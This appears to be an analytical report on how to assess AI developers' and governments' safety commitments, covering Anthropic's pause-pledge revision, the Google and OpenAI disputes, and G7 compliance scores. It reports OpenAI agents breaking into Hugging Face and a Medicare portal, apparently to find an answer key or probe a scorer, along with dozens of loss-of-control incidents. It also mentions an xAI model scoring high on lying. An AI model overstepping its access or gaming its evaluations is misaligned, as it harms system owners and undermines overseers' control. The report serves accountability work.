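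The average transparency score rose from 37 points among ten developers in October 2023 to 58 among fourteen in May 2024, measured on the same indicators. It had fallen to about 40 by the next edition, in December 2025. A straight line through the first two averages rises three points a month and would have reached full transparency in July 2025.

The first increase reflected a real gain in public information, but the change in method helped produce it. In 2023 the researchers searched for information themselves. In 2024 they asked developers to submit reports, and the average developer disclosed something new on about 17 of the 100 indicators. A company can make an easy disclosure because someone asks for it, but it can only do so once. It also has to disclose everything again for its next model, so a gain in transparency lasts only if the company keeps disclosing.

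The 18-point drop also partly reflects changes in the test and in which companies were graded. The 2025 edition introduced new indicators on how companies acquire data and monitor use, and it added Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. Whether the reversal came from the companies' conduct or from the test, the 2024 result was a poor guide to 2025. With two readings, an assessor cannot estimate how much the score moves between editions for reasons unrelated to any trend.

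The AI Safety Index followed a similar path. The seven companies graded in all three of its latest editions averaged 1.40 in summer 2025, 1.64 that winter and 1.47 in summer 2026. They lost about 70% of the winter gain in the next six months, whereas projecting that gain forward would have predicted another rise.

### Old and new promises to pause

Grades can also mislead because the promise changes between editions. Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set out capability levels and the safeguards required at each, which the company called AI Safety Levels. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outpaced the company's ability to follow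 its safety procedures. Anthropic writes in the policy's changelog that the 2024 version keeps its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, by contrast separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay in certain cases, but most of these depend on its competitors and on whether a model is "highly capable", which roughly means able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

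| Situation in which safeguards are not ready | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly leads | Pause | Delay until the safety case is strong or the significant lead is gone |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | Pause | Delay until Anthropic at least matches them |
| A competitor is level and has weak safeguards | Pause, though from October 2024 Anthropic could lower the safeguards it required | No duty to delay |
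| The model passes a danger threshold but is not highly capable | Pause | No duty to delay |

The third row matters most because a company has most to lose by stopping when it is in a close race against a careless competitor, so a prior promise to stop would matter most there. The old promise already had a gap here, since from October 2024 a footnote in the policy said that Anthropic might lower the safeguards it required if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Version 3.0 drops the duty to stop altogether in this situation, and Anthropic may go ahead by arguing that its models add little to the danger that others already pose. If that argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this does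 not commit it to pausing.

The Index's reviewers found similar retreats elsewhere and described them as a "moving goalpost". One reviewer concluded that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in its earlier frameworks, and that Meta had also backslid. An assessor should compare the old and new wording before judging either company. OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its safeguards in light of the risks other companies' models already create, but only if the overall risk of severe harm doesn't rise, OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change, and its safeguards stay more protective than those of the other companies. OpenAI also still lists a halt to development among its safeguards at the highest level of danger, so "weakened" describes its change more fairly than "voided".

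OpenAI's current text is from April 2025 and predates three of the four editions of the Index. Someone who compared only the last two editions would find no rewriting by OpenAI, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all issued new texts between February and April 2026.

### The companies' reasons

Anthropic's central argument is that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one careful company stopped while the rest continued, it argues, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company, in a statement to Business Insider, cited "heightened competition" and the lack of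 effective regulation.

Anthropic's (2026) post accompanying the new policy adds reasons drawn from experience. The company had expected its capability thresholds to give clear signals, but its models passed most of the quick biology tests without settling whether they were dangerous. A long laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models arrived before such studies finished. The company had hoped that governments would act as the risks became obvious, but they moved slowly. Some safeguards may also be beyond any single company. Anthropic cites a RAND report that describes the strictest standard of protection for model weights as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies.

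Some of these reasons are better than others. Anthropic learned that the thresholds were ambiguous by trying to apply them, and anyone who applied the old policy honestly would have had the same problem. An impossible requirement is also a bad one, because it tempts a company to define the danger level so that its models never quite reach it. Anthropic says it could have made the higher levels easy to meet and chose not to. Competition is a weaker reason, because Anthropic already had competitors in 2023, and the possibility that they wouldn't stop was always the obvious objection to a unilateral pledge. If competition is enough to justify withdrawing the pledge, outsiders should have given it less weight when Anthropic made it.

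By June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had expressed support for a pause. As the Future of Life Institute points out, each of these positions depends on several well-resourced companies in several countries stopping together, under terms that everyone can verify. None of the companies promised to go first or defined what would trigger or end a pause, so these statements "cannot be checked" as commitments.

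### Scoring a pledge whose text has changed

Whether a commitment was met can depend on which version of its text graders use, as a minor episode from 2024 shows. Anthropic had promised to evaluate its models every three months and finished one round three days late. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) disclosed the delay, explained that the extra time had produced better tests, and said that its new policy extended the interval to six months. The commitment was narrowly "not met" under the original text, but the same evaluations were well within the new interval. The revision itself counts as "withdrawn or rewritten", though Anthropic disclosed the miss and gave a plausible reason.

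The pause pledge works the same way, with much more at stake.

| What the assessor scores | Verdict on the pause pledge | What the verdict leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| The original text, to 24 February 2026 | Met at the one level Anthropic says it reached; not yet due at higher levels | That the pledge no longer exists |
| The text in force | Cannot be checked, since it depends on Anthropic's view of its rivals | That the company once promised more |
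| The act of revision | Withdrawn or rewritten | Whether Anthropic behaved well while the pledge stood |

The "met" in the first row relies on Anthropic's own account. The company says it put its third level of safeguards in place for relevant models in May 2025, at a reasonable cost. That same month, it narrowed the level's security requirement so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. An assessor who used only the text in force at the end of May would have missed this change. The original pledge was hard to test at higher levels anyway, because Anthropic had left most of their safeguards undefined.

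Critics go further and treat the rewrite as a breach. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now see no value in any laboratory's safety pledges. The timing gives them some support, because a promise to stop is only useful if it still holds when stopping becomes hard. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that its newest model had not reached the threshold for automating AI research, but that confidently ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult. It replaced the policy two weeks later.

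In Anthropic's defence, it had always called the policy a living document, it published its reasons, and nothing in its account shows that it trained a model the old text would have forbidden. The disagreement is about whether the original promise included a right to change it. If it did, changing it was not a breach, but the promise was weaker than it sounded. "Withdrawn or rewritten" fits better than "not met", which would imply conduct for which there is no evidence. The pledge lasted 29 months, and its withdrawal should still count in full in assessing whether such pledges last.

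The AI Safety Index shows the effect of rewritten pledges more clearly in its comments than in its grades. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute's first recommendation to the company is to reverse it. Yet Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B- in the edition that followed the rewrite. Both assessments can be right, because the new policy also brought more detailed risk reports and outside review of some of them. But someone who read only the grades would conclude that the framework had improved, without learning that Anthropic had dropped its best-known promise.

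An assessor can avoid this by scoring each clause separately and recording each revision's date, its direction, the notice given, and how close the company was to the condition that would have triggered the old promise. Version 3.0, for example, is weaker on pausing and stronger on outside review, and Anthropic gave no notice, announcing it on the day it took effect. The record needs frequent updating, since the changelog in a later copy of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026. The Index's evidence ran to 3 June, but its comparison of frameworks used version 3.2, which version 3.3 had replaced a week before that.

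A company also can't change a promise it made jointly with others by editing its own policy. At Seoul, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta each promised to publish a framework committing it not to develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards cannot keep the model's risks below the thresholds the company had set. The Seoul text contains no exception for what competitors do, but version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy makes its duty to delay depend on that. Anthropic's Seoul promise is therefore at best "partly met", whatever verdict the company earns under its own policy. The same test applies to the other three companies.

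## Investigating single alleged breaches

A grade sums up dozens of judgments about a company. An investigation asks whether the company broke one promise on one occasion, and this narrower question can get a firmer answer because an assessor can follow the event day by day. The work has five steps:

1. Fix the wording in force on the day of the event. Anything the company published later to explain the wording is part of its defence.
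2. Build a timeline, recording where each date comes from.
3. Obtain the company's account, both of the facts and of what it thinks it promised.
4. Look for an account from someone who neither made the promise nor accuses the company of breaking it, and note who gave that person access to the evidence.
5. Give a verdict on each clause, with the fact or reading that would change it.

The wording comes first because an assessor who starts from a bad event can usually find some promise that it seems to break.

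### Google's missing model card

On 25 March 2025, Google let anyone use its new model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, for free without publishing a model card. That August, a group of UK parliamentarians accused Google in an open letter of a "failure to honour" its international safety commitments. The campaign group PauseAI set out the detailed case in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, which relies on two clauses of the Seoul commitments. In clause I, companies promise to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". In clause VIII, they promise to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments take part in assessing those risks.

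Neither clause mentions a model card. The promise to publish a report on each significant new model comes from the 2023 White House commitments, as Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology pointed out to Fortune (2025) in April. The missing card is therefore mainly evidence about whether Google kept its White House promise, while its silence about government testing is evidence about whether it kept its Seoul promise.

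| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google releases the model |
| 3 April | Google's head of product for Gemini says there is no card because the release is "experimental" |
| 9 April | Google says it tested the model internally before release, but doesn't say whether the UK AI Security Institute tested it |
| 16 April | Google publishes a model card that doesn't mention outside testing |
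| 28 April | Google adds a mention of "third party external testers", without naming them |
| 29 August | Google DeepMind names the UK institute as one of its testers |

Google DeepMind replied to the letter in a statement to TIME and other outlets. It said that it was "fulfilling our public commitments", including those made at Seoul, and that the institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5. Google also said it had shared the model with the institute only after the March release. If so, the institute's results can't have informed the decision to release it.

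The UK government could have settled much of this, since it co-hosted the Seoul summit and runs the institute. When a member of parliament asked what assessment it had made of Google's compliance, the minister Feryal Clark answered on 7 July that the government expected all signatories "to stand by their agreements". In her answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025), she did not say whether Google had complied.

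The verdicts on the three clauses differ. Google met the White House promise, but not until 22 days after it released the model to the public. The promise sets no deadline, though anyone who thinks a safety report should accompany the release will find "met" too generous. The parliamentarians seem to have noticed the missing deadline, because they asked Google to set a timeline for future reports. They also complained about quality. In August, Fortune (2025) reported that critics called the first card "minimal" and said it lacked substantive detail on external evaluations.

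Clause I "cannot be checked". It requires companies to assess risks, and Google says it did so internally. PauseAI's charge that the late report violated the "spirit" of this clause wrongly assumes that the clause also requires publication.

PauseAI has a better case on clause VIII, which it says Google "explicitly violated". The words "if at all" allow a company to comply by saying that no government took part, so about the only way to fail is to say nothing. Google said nothing for five months, even when a reporter asked. By the end of August it had named the institute but explained little about its role, so the verdict is "partly met". A published account of what the institute tested, and when, would raise the verdict to "met".

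### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. The dispute is mostly about how long the company took to tell anyone.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) dates the event to 19 June, while The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* gives 18 June. Both dates are right, because the event happened before dawn in eastern Australia, when it was still the previous day in America. The difference matters little here, but it could determine whether a 72-hour deadline was met.

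The Australian dates divide the delay into parts with different causes:

- From 19 June to 12 August, 54 days, there is no sign that OpenAI knew. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review, and may have found it somewhat earlier.
- From 12 August to 10 September, 29 days, OpenAI knew and did not tell the Australian government.
- OpenAI's email then sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public.
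- The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

OpenAI told Australia about the event 83 days after it happened. The first 54 days were a failure of monitoring, and the last 29 were a delay in disclosure. A faster notification rule would not have shortened the first period.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. "Our response here was not good enough," he said, adding that the company had learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information". That suggests OpenAI had been waiting until it knew more. An admission like this is strong evidence because it harms the person making it. Independent evidence came later, when the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages at a senator's request. These show when the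 email arrived and when someone read it, as well as the government's own delay, which it had little reason to publicise. Establishing when OpenAI learned of the breach still depends on the company's records.

Kwon admitted poor conduct, which is different from a broken promise. None of the White House or summit commitments that OpenAI had signed by September set a deadline for telling the owner of a computer system that an AI agent had entered it. The company signed the Joint Commitment on 29 September, after it had notified Australia. In a September statement about another incident, quoted in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, OpenAI said the industry did "not yet have a clear standard" for reporting such behaviour. This appears to be true, though it is convenient for a company that reported late. An assessor can record that OpenAI, by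 its own account, handled the disclosure badly, but has no clause to mark "not met".

The 54 days OpenAI took to notice the intrusion may be more damaging, because they bear on something it allegedly did tell the public. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November 2026, accuses the company of assuring the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight. If OpenAI said that explicitly, the delay is good evidence against the claim. The complaint's opening pages paraphrase the assurances, so an assessor would need the original statements first.

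Kwon also told the inquiry that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately. The next investigator can test that promise once someone decides how many hours "immediately" allows and whether to count them from the first suspicion or from confirmation.

### A complaint under California's SB 53

California's SB 53 has required large developers to follow their own safety frameworks since January 2026. It also forbids them from making misleading statements about their compliance. In February, the Midas Project made what may be the first public complaint under the law, days after OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

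OpenAI wrote in the model's safety report that this was its first launch treated as "High capability" in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, that rating brings extra safeguards. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that The Midas Project alleged OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards meant to stop it from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

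OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that these safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said the model had not shown such autonomy. OpenAI had given this interpretation in the safety report it published with the model. That report shows how OpenAI interpreted its commitment but could not change it, because the April 2025 framework was still in force that day.

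If The Midas Project reads the framework correctly, a High cybersecurity rating is enough by itself to require the safeguards. OpenAI then broke its framework, because its defence is that it didn't need them. If OpenAI's reading is correct, the verdict depends on whether the model lacked long-range autonomy, which OpenAI says it has no definitive way to measure. It relied on proxy tests and the judgment of its own experts. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The verdict on OpenAI's reading is therefore "cannot be checked", and neither reading leads to a verdict of "met".

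There are two reasons to lean towards "not met". First, courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and OpenAI wrote its framework alone and could have clarified it before the release. Second, OpenAI was cautious about one uncertainty but not about a similar one. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence that it had reached the threshold, but when it lacked a definitive test for autonomy, it concluded that the safeguards did not apply. Still, informed people disagree about how to read the wording, and a court could decide otherwise.

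More precise wording would have helped, though perhaps less than one would hope. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that xAI's framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week after publishing the framework, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher writes for The Midas Project, so this is the accuser's account. Still, having a numerical limit at least narrowed the argument from what the limit was to which models it covered.

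No regulator has published a finding on the OpenAI complaint. The attorney general's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office's November lawsuit accuses OpenAI of failing to follow "its own internal policies", but the case arose from the Hugging Face break-in, and the lawsuit's title page cites California's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves, whereas Gallagher puts the maximum under SB 53 at $1 million per violation. The unfair-competition claim, on which no court has ruled, rests partly on allegedly misleading statements, much like the argument for FTC enforcement of the Joint Commitment.

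### Company and outside reports on Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is useful for comparing accounts because several organisations investigated it with different access. OpenAI could use its own logs and question its own staff, while Hugging Face could see what happened on its own servers. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that misbehave, published outside reports on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its report.

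The accounts differ on what the agents were trying to do. In an August letter to OpenAI from several states, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) wrote that the agent broke in to steal an answer key and cheat on its evaluation. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, summarise OpenAI's July disclosure in much the same way. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. It examined the agents' reasoning and collaboration, which it could hardly have studied without OpenAI's records. The entry was unauthorised either way, but a company that misunderstands why it happened may fix the wrong part of its tests.

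They also differ on whether OpenAI noticed the problem itself. Freedman and Hadfield write that Hugging Face's security team spotted suspicious activity and that OpenAI says it did too. California says in its complaint that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. This difference matters more than motive for judging a promise to monitor models, and the dates of OpenAI's internal alerts would settle it.

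The outsiders depended on OpenAI for much of this evidence. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the company says it commissioned and published an independent report. An invited investigator may hesitate to offend the company that invited it, as METR has acknowledged. But legal power did not clearly produce better access. California served a subpoena on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), and the state's complaint says OpenAI's responses to subpoenas contained little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If that is right, METR learned more by invitation than California did by subpoena, though OpenAI says it has engaged constructively.

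### Which breaches come to light

Investigations can identify the step at which a promise failed, but they can't show how often promises fail, because the cases aren't chosen at random. Campaigners could complain about Google and GPT-5.3-Codex because they could compare public documents with public promises. Hugging Face noticed an attack on its own systems. OpenAI discussed the "wiki incident" publicly only after a Reuters story. OpenAI's own review found the Medicare breach, and Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the company agreed the breach might have stayed hidden without OpenAI's email.

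Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public knows about last summer's hacking failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. This conclusion supports the licensed outside verifiers they favour, and they somewhat overstate it, since Hugging Face had detected the attack on its systems and could have gone public on its own. Their account of Anthropic supports the claim better. Anthropic's models had broken into three outside companies, but Anthropic found out only months later, when it checked its records after OpenAI's announcement, and its public record would have looked better if it had not checked.

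A company that investigates more thoroughly can appear worse than one that investigates less. Suppose one company's agents break into outside systems 100 times in a year, and a thorough review finds 80 of the break-ins. A rival's agents do so 400 times, but the rival investigates only complaints and finds 10. The published counts would show eight times as many break-ins at the first company, although it actually had a quarter as many.

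Something like this may be happening to OpenAI. It told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and he then called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that nobody has separately confirmed 80 cyberattacks. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* carries OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified. This complaint has some force, since there is no comparable figure to cite against a laboratory that has not searched its logs, but it is not a defence to the 80 cases themselves.

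The SB 53 dispute shows the same perverse incentive. The Midas Project was able to make its case because OpenAI rated the model High as a precaution and published the rating. A developer that waited for proof before applying that rating would not have triggered any safeguards and would probably not have drawn a complaint.

Assessors can reduce this bias by recording how each case was found and comparing counts only between companies that searched equally hard. They should also expect counts to rise while a search is under way. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, so its total may well keep growing even if its agents are now behaving better.

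## Scoring governments on promises to cooperate

Governments make many of their AI promises at summits, where they tend to pledge "support" or "cooperation" and rarely commit to a specific action by a set date. The longest-running attempt to score such pledges comes from the G7 Research Group, a network of academics, students and professionals based at the University of Toronto. Every year since 1996, its volunteers have checked whether each G7 country and the European Union did what their leaders promised at the summit. Since 2002 the group has also published an interim report about halfway to the next summit, so readers can compare its six-month verdicts on the promises with its final ones.

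### From member scores to a percentage

The G7 leaders made 148 commitments at Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025. *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) assesses 20 of them, using public evidence of what each member did between 18 June 2025 and 1 June 2026. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for failing to comply or acting against the commitment. The report averages the eight members' scores and converts the result to a percentage with the formula (average + 1) ÷ 2.

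One of the 20 promises was to "sustain investments" in programmes that help small and medium-sized firms adopt AI. The table compares the final scores with those in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Interim Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026), which covers the period to 28 December 2025.

| | Canada | France | Germany | Italy | Japan | UK | US | EU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
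| Interim | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 | +0.50 |
| Final | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 | +0.75 |

In the final report, six members got +1 and two got 0, so the average is 6 ÷ 8, or +0.75. Adding 1 and halving gives 0.875, which the report rounds to 88%. This doesn't mean governments did 88% of what they promised, because a commitment scores 50% both when every member partly keeps it and when half keep it and half ignore it. With only eight members, changing one member's score by one step moves the result by about 6 percentage points.

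Across all 20 commitments the final average was +0.61, or 80%, down from 92% for the 2024 Apulia summit and 96% for the 2023 Hiroshima summit. Much of the fall since 2024 probably came from the G7 choosing harder promises in 2025, such as a roadmap for trade in critical minerals, which scored 31%, rather than from members getting worse at keeping them. *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) gives 2024 scores for three subjects that came up in similar terms in 2025. Three subjects are too few to prove much, but none of their scores fell. Members scored 94% on closing digital divides and 100% on border management in both years, and their score on migrant smuggling and trafficking rose from 69% to 88%.

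### Why effort can earn full marks

The three-point scale is too general to apply directly, so the analysts write separate criteria for each commitment. In 2024, for example, the leaders promised efforts to make AI a source of inclusion and equal opportunity for workers. Rudolph and MacKellar scored it like this:

- +1 for at least four strong actions, such as setting up retraining programmes or funding research on how AI will change work.
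- 0 for one to three strong actions, or at least four weak ones, such as attending a meeting or expressing support.
- −1 for no strong action and fewer than four weak ones, for acting against the promise, or for promoting AI at work without doing anything for inclusion.

The 2025 criteria for a promise on training people for quantum-technology jobs are more elaborate. For full marks, van Nieuwstadt and Goheen required a member to address both women and communities left behind by globalisation, take at least three strong actions of at least two kinds, and support three of four listed skill areas. A partial score requires one strong action or three weak ones according to their explanation, but two strong actions or three weak ones according to their scoring table. A member with exactly one strong action could therefore get a different score depending on which version the analyst followed.

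All of these criteria count what governments did. The 2024 promise used the word "ensure", which the analysts defined as making something certain to happen, yet a member could earn +1 without evidence that workers' opportunities had become more equal. Canada got full marks for a long list of funding announcements, launches and meetings. The list included a fund of up to 300 million Canadian dollars to help smaller firms get computing power, and a conversation about AI and trade between Canada's prime minister and Indonesia's president. The item closest to an outcome was a telecommunications project that aimed to create 190 jobs. One joint statement by G7 science ministers also appears as evidence for both Canada and France, so a single meeting can count towards several members' scores.

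Scoring actions is reasonable when the promise is about actions. The leaders promised in 2025 to sustain investments in AI programmes for smaller firms, and a government that kept funding them complied even if no firm took any interest. *Implementing the G7 AI Adoption Roadmap*, by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, lists 174 million dollars in Canadian funding over three years for such programmes. France has a €24 million fund to reduce the risk of smaller firms' AI investments, according to *G7 France: The Évian Summit*, a collection of articles published for the 2026 summit. An assessor can check both of these outputs within a year.

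The outcome would be more small firms using AI productively. The G7's *SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (2025) gives a baseline for Germany, where 28.2% of firms with 50 to 249 employees used AI, compared with 16.9% of those with 10 to 49. A later survey using the same method could show whether these figures rose, but not whether Germany did better than Italy, because the national surveys use different methods and the blueprint warns against close comparison. A rise would also not prove that the government's programmes caused it.

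An older, more demanding scale published by the G7 Research Group defined "full implementation" to mean that the "welfare target is substantially achieved". If the analysts applied that standard to the Kananaskis commitments, they could give very few final verdicts after one year, and many of those would depend on events that no government controls. The current method avoids these problems by measuring effort, which is useful as long as readers don't take "88% compliance" as a measure of success.

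### What changed between six months and a year

The average compliance score for the Kananaskis commitments rose from 75% in the interim report to 80% in the final one. Scores rose for twelve commitments, fell for one and stayed the same for seven. The biggest change was in the score for protecting data and communications against quantum computers, which rose from 63% to 88% because four members moved from partial to full compliance.

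Comparing the 160 individual member scores shows more clearly what an early verdict was worth.

| Interim score | Number of scores | Unchanged in the final report | Rose | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 92 | 91 | not possible | 1 |
| 0 | 56 | 41 | 15 | 0 |
| −1 | 12 | 8 | 4 | not possible |

Early full marks almost always lasted, while more than a quarter of the lower scores improved in the next five months. The criteria partly explain this, because they count actions taken so far. A lower score can always rise as a government does more, but a government that has taken four strong actions keeps its +1 unless it cancels a programme or acts against the promise. The final report also builds on the interim one, so its scores aren't independent of the earlier ones, and some may have risen because analysts found evidence they had missed.

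Only the American score on peace and stability in the Middle East fell, from +1 to −1. It is doubtful that this promise belonged in the assessment. Under the analysts' guide, the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026), a goal such as "peace" is usually too general to count as a commitment unless something more precise accompanies it.

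A year earlier, the United States' score fell from 95% in the interim report on the Apulia summit, which covered the period to 20 December 2024, to 75% in the final report, which ran to 15 May 2025. A new president took office between those dates. The G7's average still rose from 88% to 92% because most other members improved, so anyone looking only at the average would have missed the US decline. A change of government can undo a promise faster than ordinary neglect, so an interim score from just before an election deserves less confidence.

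Average scores are steadier than scores for single commitments. For all six summits from 2020 to 2025, the final average was 3 to 5 points above the interim one, and the summits with the best interim averages also had the best final ones. An assessor at six months could have predicted the final average fairly well by adding about 4 points. That method would have been far off for single commitments such as the 2024 promise on food security, which rose from 56% to 88%.

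Assessors who score a promise early also need to state whether it was due. The leaders had promised to develop the critical-minerals roadmap by the end of 2025, according to the Canadian Chamber of Commerce's *Alignment of G7 Joint Statements with B7 Recommendations* (2025). The interim report's evidence stopped three days before that deadline, but four members had already received −1. "Not yet due" would have been fairer. After the deadline, three members still had −1 and nobody had +1, so the early pessimism proved mostly right. But an assessor in December couldn't have known that, so it doesn't justify the early score.

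These results suggest that, at six months, a score of "met" is fairly safe if the promise was to produce something and that thing exists. "Not met" is safe only after a deadline has passed, and a partial result may just mean that work is still under way. Both windows ended within a year of the summit, so the comparison doesn't cover longer periods. It can't show, for example, whether France will still be helping small firms adopt AI in 2030.

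### Which AI promises the analysts chose

The 20 Kananaskis commitments were not a random sample of the 148. *Raising compliance with G20 commitments*, which describes the same method applied to the G20, explains that analysts pick the promises that best represent a summit's main priorities and achievements. This is a sensible way to keep the work manageable, but the 80% can't be generalized to the other 128 promises.

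AI was one of the summit's main subjects. Goheen and van Nieuwstadt (2026), in *G7 compliance from Kananaskis to Évian amid shifting priorities*, put 47% of the summit's commitments under the digital economy. G7 France: The Évian Summit's *G7 performance on artificial intelligence, information technology and digitalisation* counts 70 technology commitments, of which just over two thirds, or about 47, are on AI. The analysts assessed two that mention AI by name, the promise to smaller firms and a promise to use AI in energy systems and supply chains. Both concern adoption, and both scored 88%.

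A headline announcing that the G7 had kept 88% of its AI promises would be misleading, because neither of the two promises scored required any government to test a dangerous model, set a safety standard or help another country deal with an AI accident. The leaders are mostly to blame, since they emphasised AI adoption at Kananaskis. The analysts chose promises that represented the summit, so their sample reflected that emphasis.

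The choice of subject also affected the overall average. The six digital commitments, including those on quantum technology, averaged 91% in the final report, and the other fourteen averaged 76%. But Nancy Scott, the research group's legal adviser, gives an average of 74% for the 22 digital commitments the group has assessed over the years, slightly below the G7's overall average of 78%.

The G7 has made promises closer to safety. Tech Policy Press' *How Canada Can Advance International AI Governance at the G7* points out that when members adopted the Hiroshima code of conduct in 2023, they agreed in principle to develop monitoring tools to "help organizations stay accountable". The OECD's voluntary questionnaire is such a tool, but it is much less clear whether it makes developers more accountable. In May 2026, the G7's digital and technology ministers (2026) agreed a declaration with commitments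 on AI safety as well as adoption, so future assessors will have more relevant promises to choose from.

### The AI summits: what exists and what lapsed

No comparable group has published repeated scores for the AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023, but the same distinction between outputs and outcomes applies to them. Much of the Bletchley Declaration would not count as a commitment under the coding manual, which excludes general statements of aspiration. The more definite promises led to some outputs.

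| Summit | What was promised | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Governments would meet again in 2024 and support shared research on frontier AI safety | The Seoul summit, and an international scientific report on AI safety led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Governments would link their AI safety institutes and work towards shared thresholds for severe risks, with proposals to discuss before the Paris summit | A network of institutes, launched in November 2024, but no thresholds in the Paris statement |
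| Paris, February 2025 | Signatories would promote AI that is inclusive and sustainable | Current AI, a foundation for public-interest projects, but no measure of whether AI became more inclusive |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Companies would share aggregated findings on how people use AI | No deadline against which to judge them |

The scientific report is probably the clearest success. Governments had asked for a shared account of the evidence, and Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024 and a full one in January 2025. So the commitment to produce the report was met. Publication alone doesn't show whether the report led ministers to make better decisions.

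Governments have a worse record on shared risk thresholds, which matter more. At Seoul, more than two dozen governments said they wanted to work out when a model's capabilities would pose severe risks without adequate safeguards. Outsiders could have compared agreed thresholds with those in the companies' own safety frameworks. The governments presented the proposals as an ambition, with no duty to adopt them, so "not met" would be too harsh for the promise as a whole. But the Paris summit was the natural time to produce a result, and the Paris statement contained no thresholds. An assessor should record that this part of the Seoul agenda lapsed, even though no government announced abandoning it.

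The signatories also changed. The United Kingdom, which hosted the first summit at Bletchley, and the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, both signed there. Both attended the third summit, in Paris, so they had not left the series, but they declined to sign its main statement. A count of signatures would not show this loss, because about sixty countries and organisations signed in Paris, roughly twice as many as at Bletchley. Losing those two signatures probably mattered more for frontier AI than gaining thirty others.

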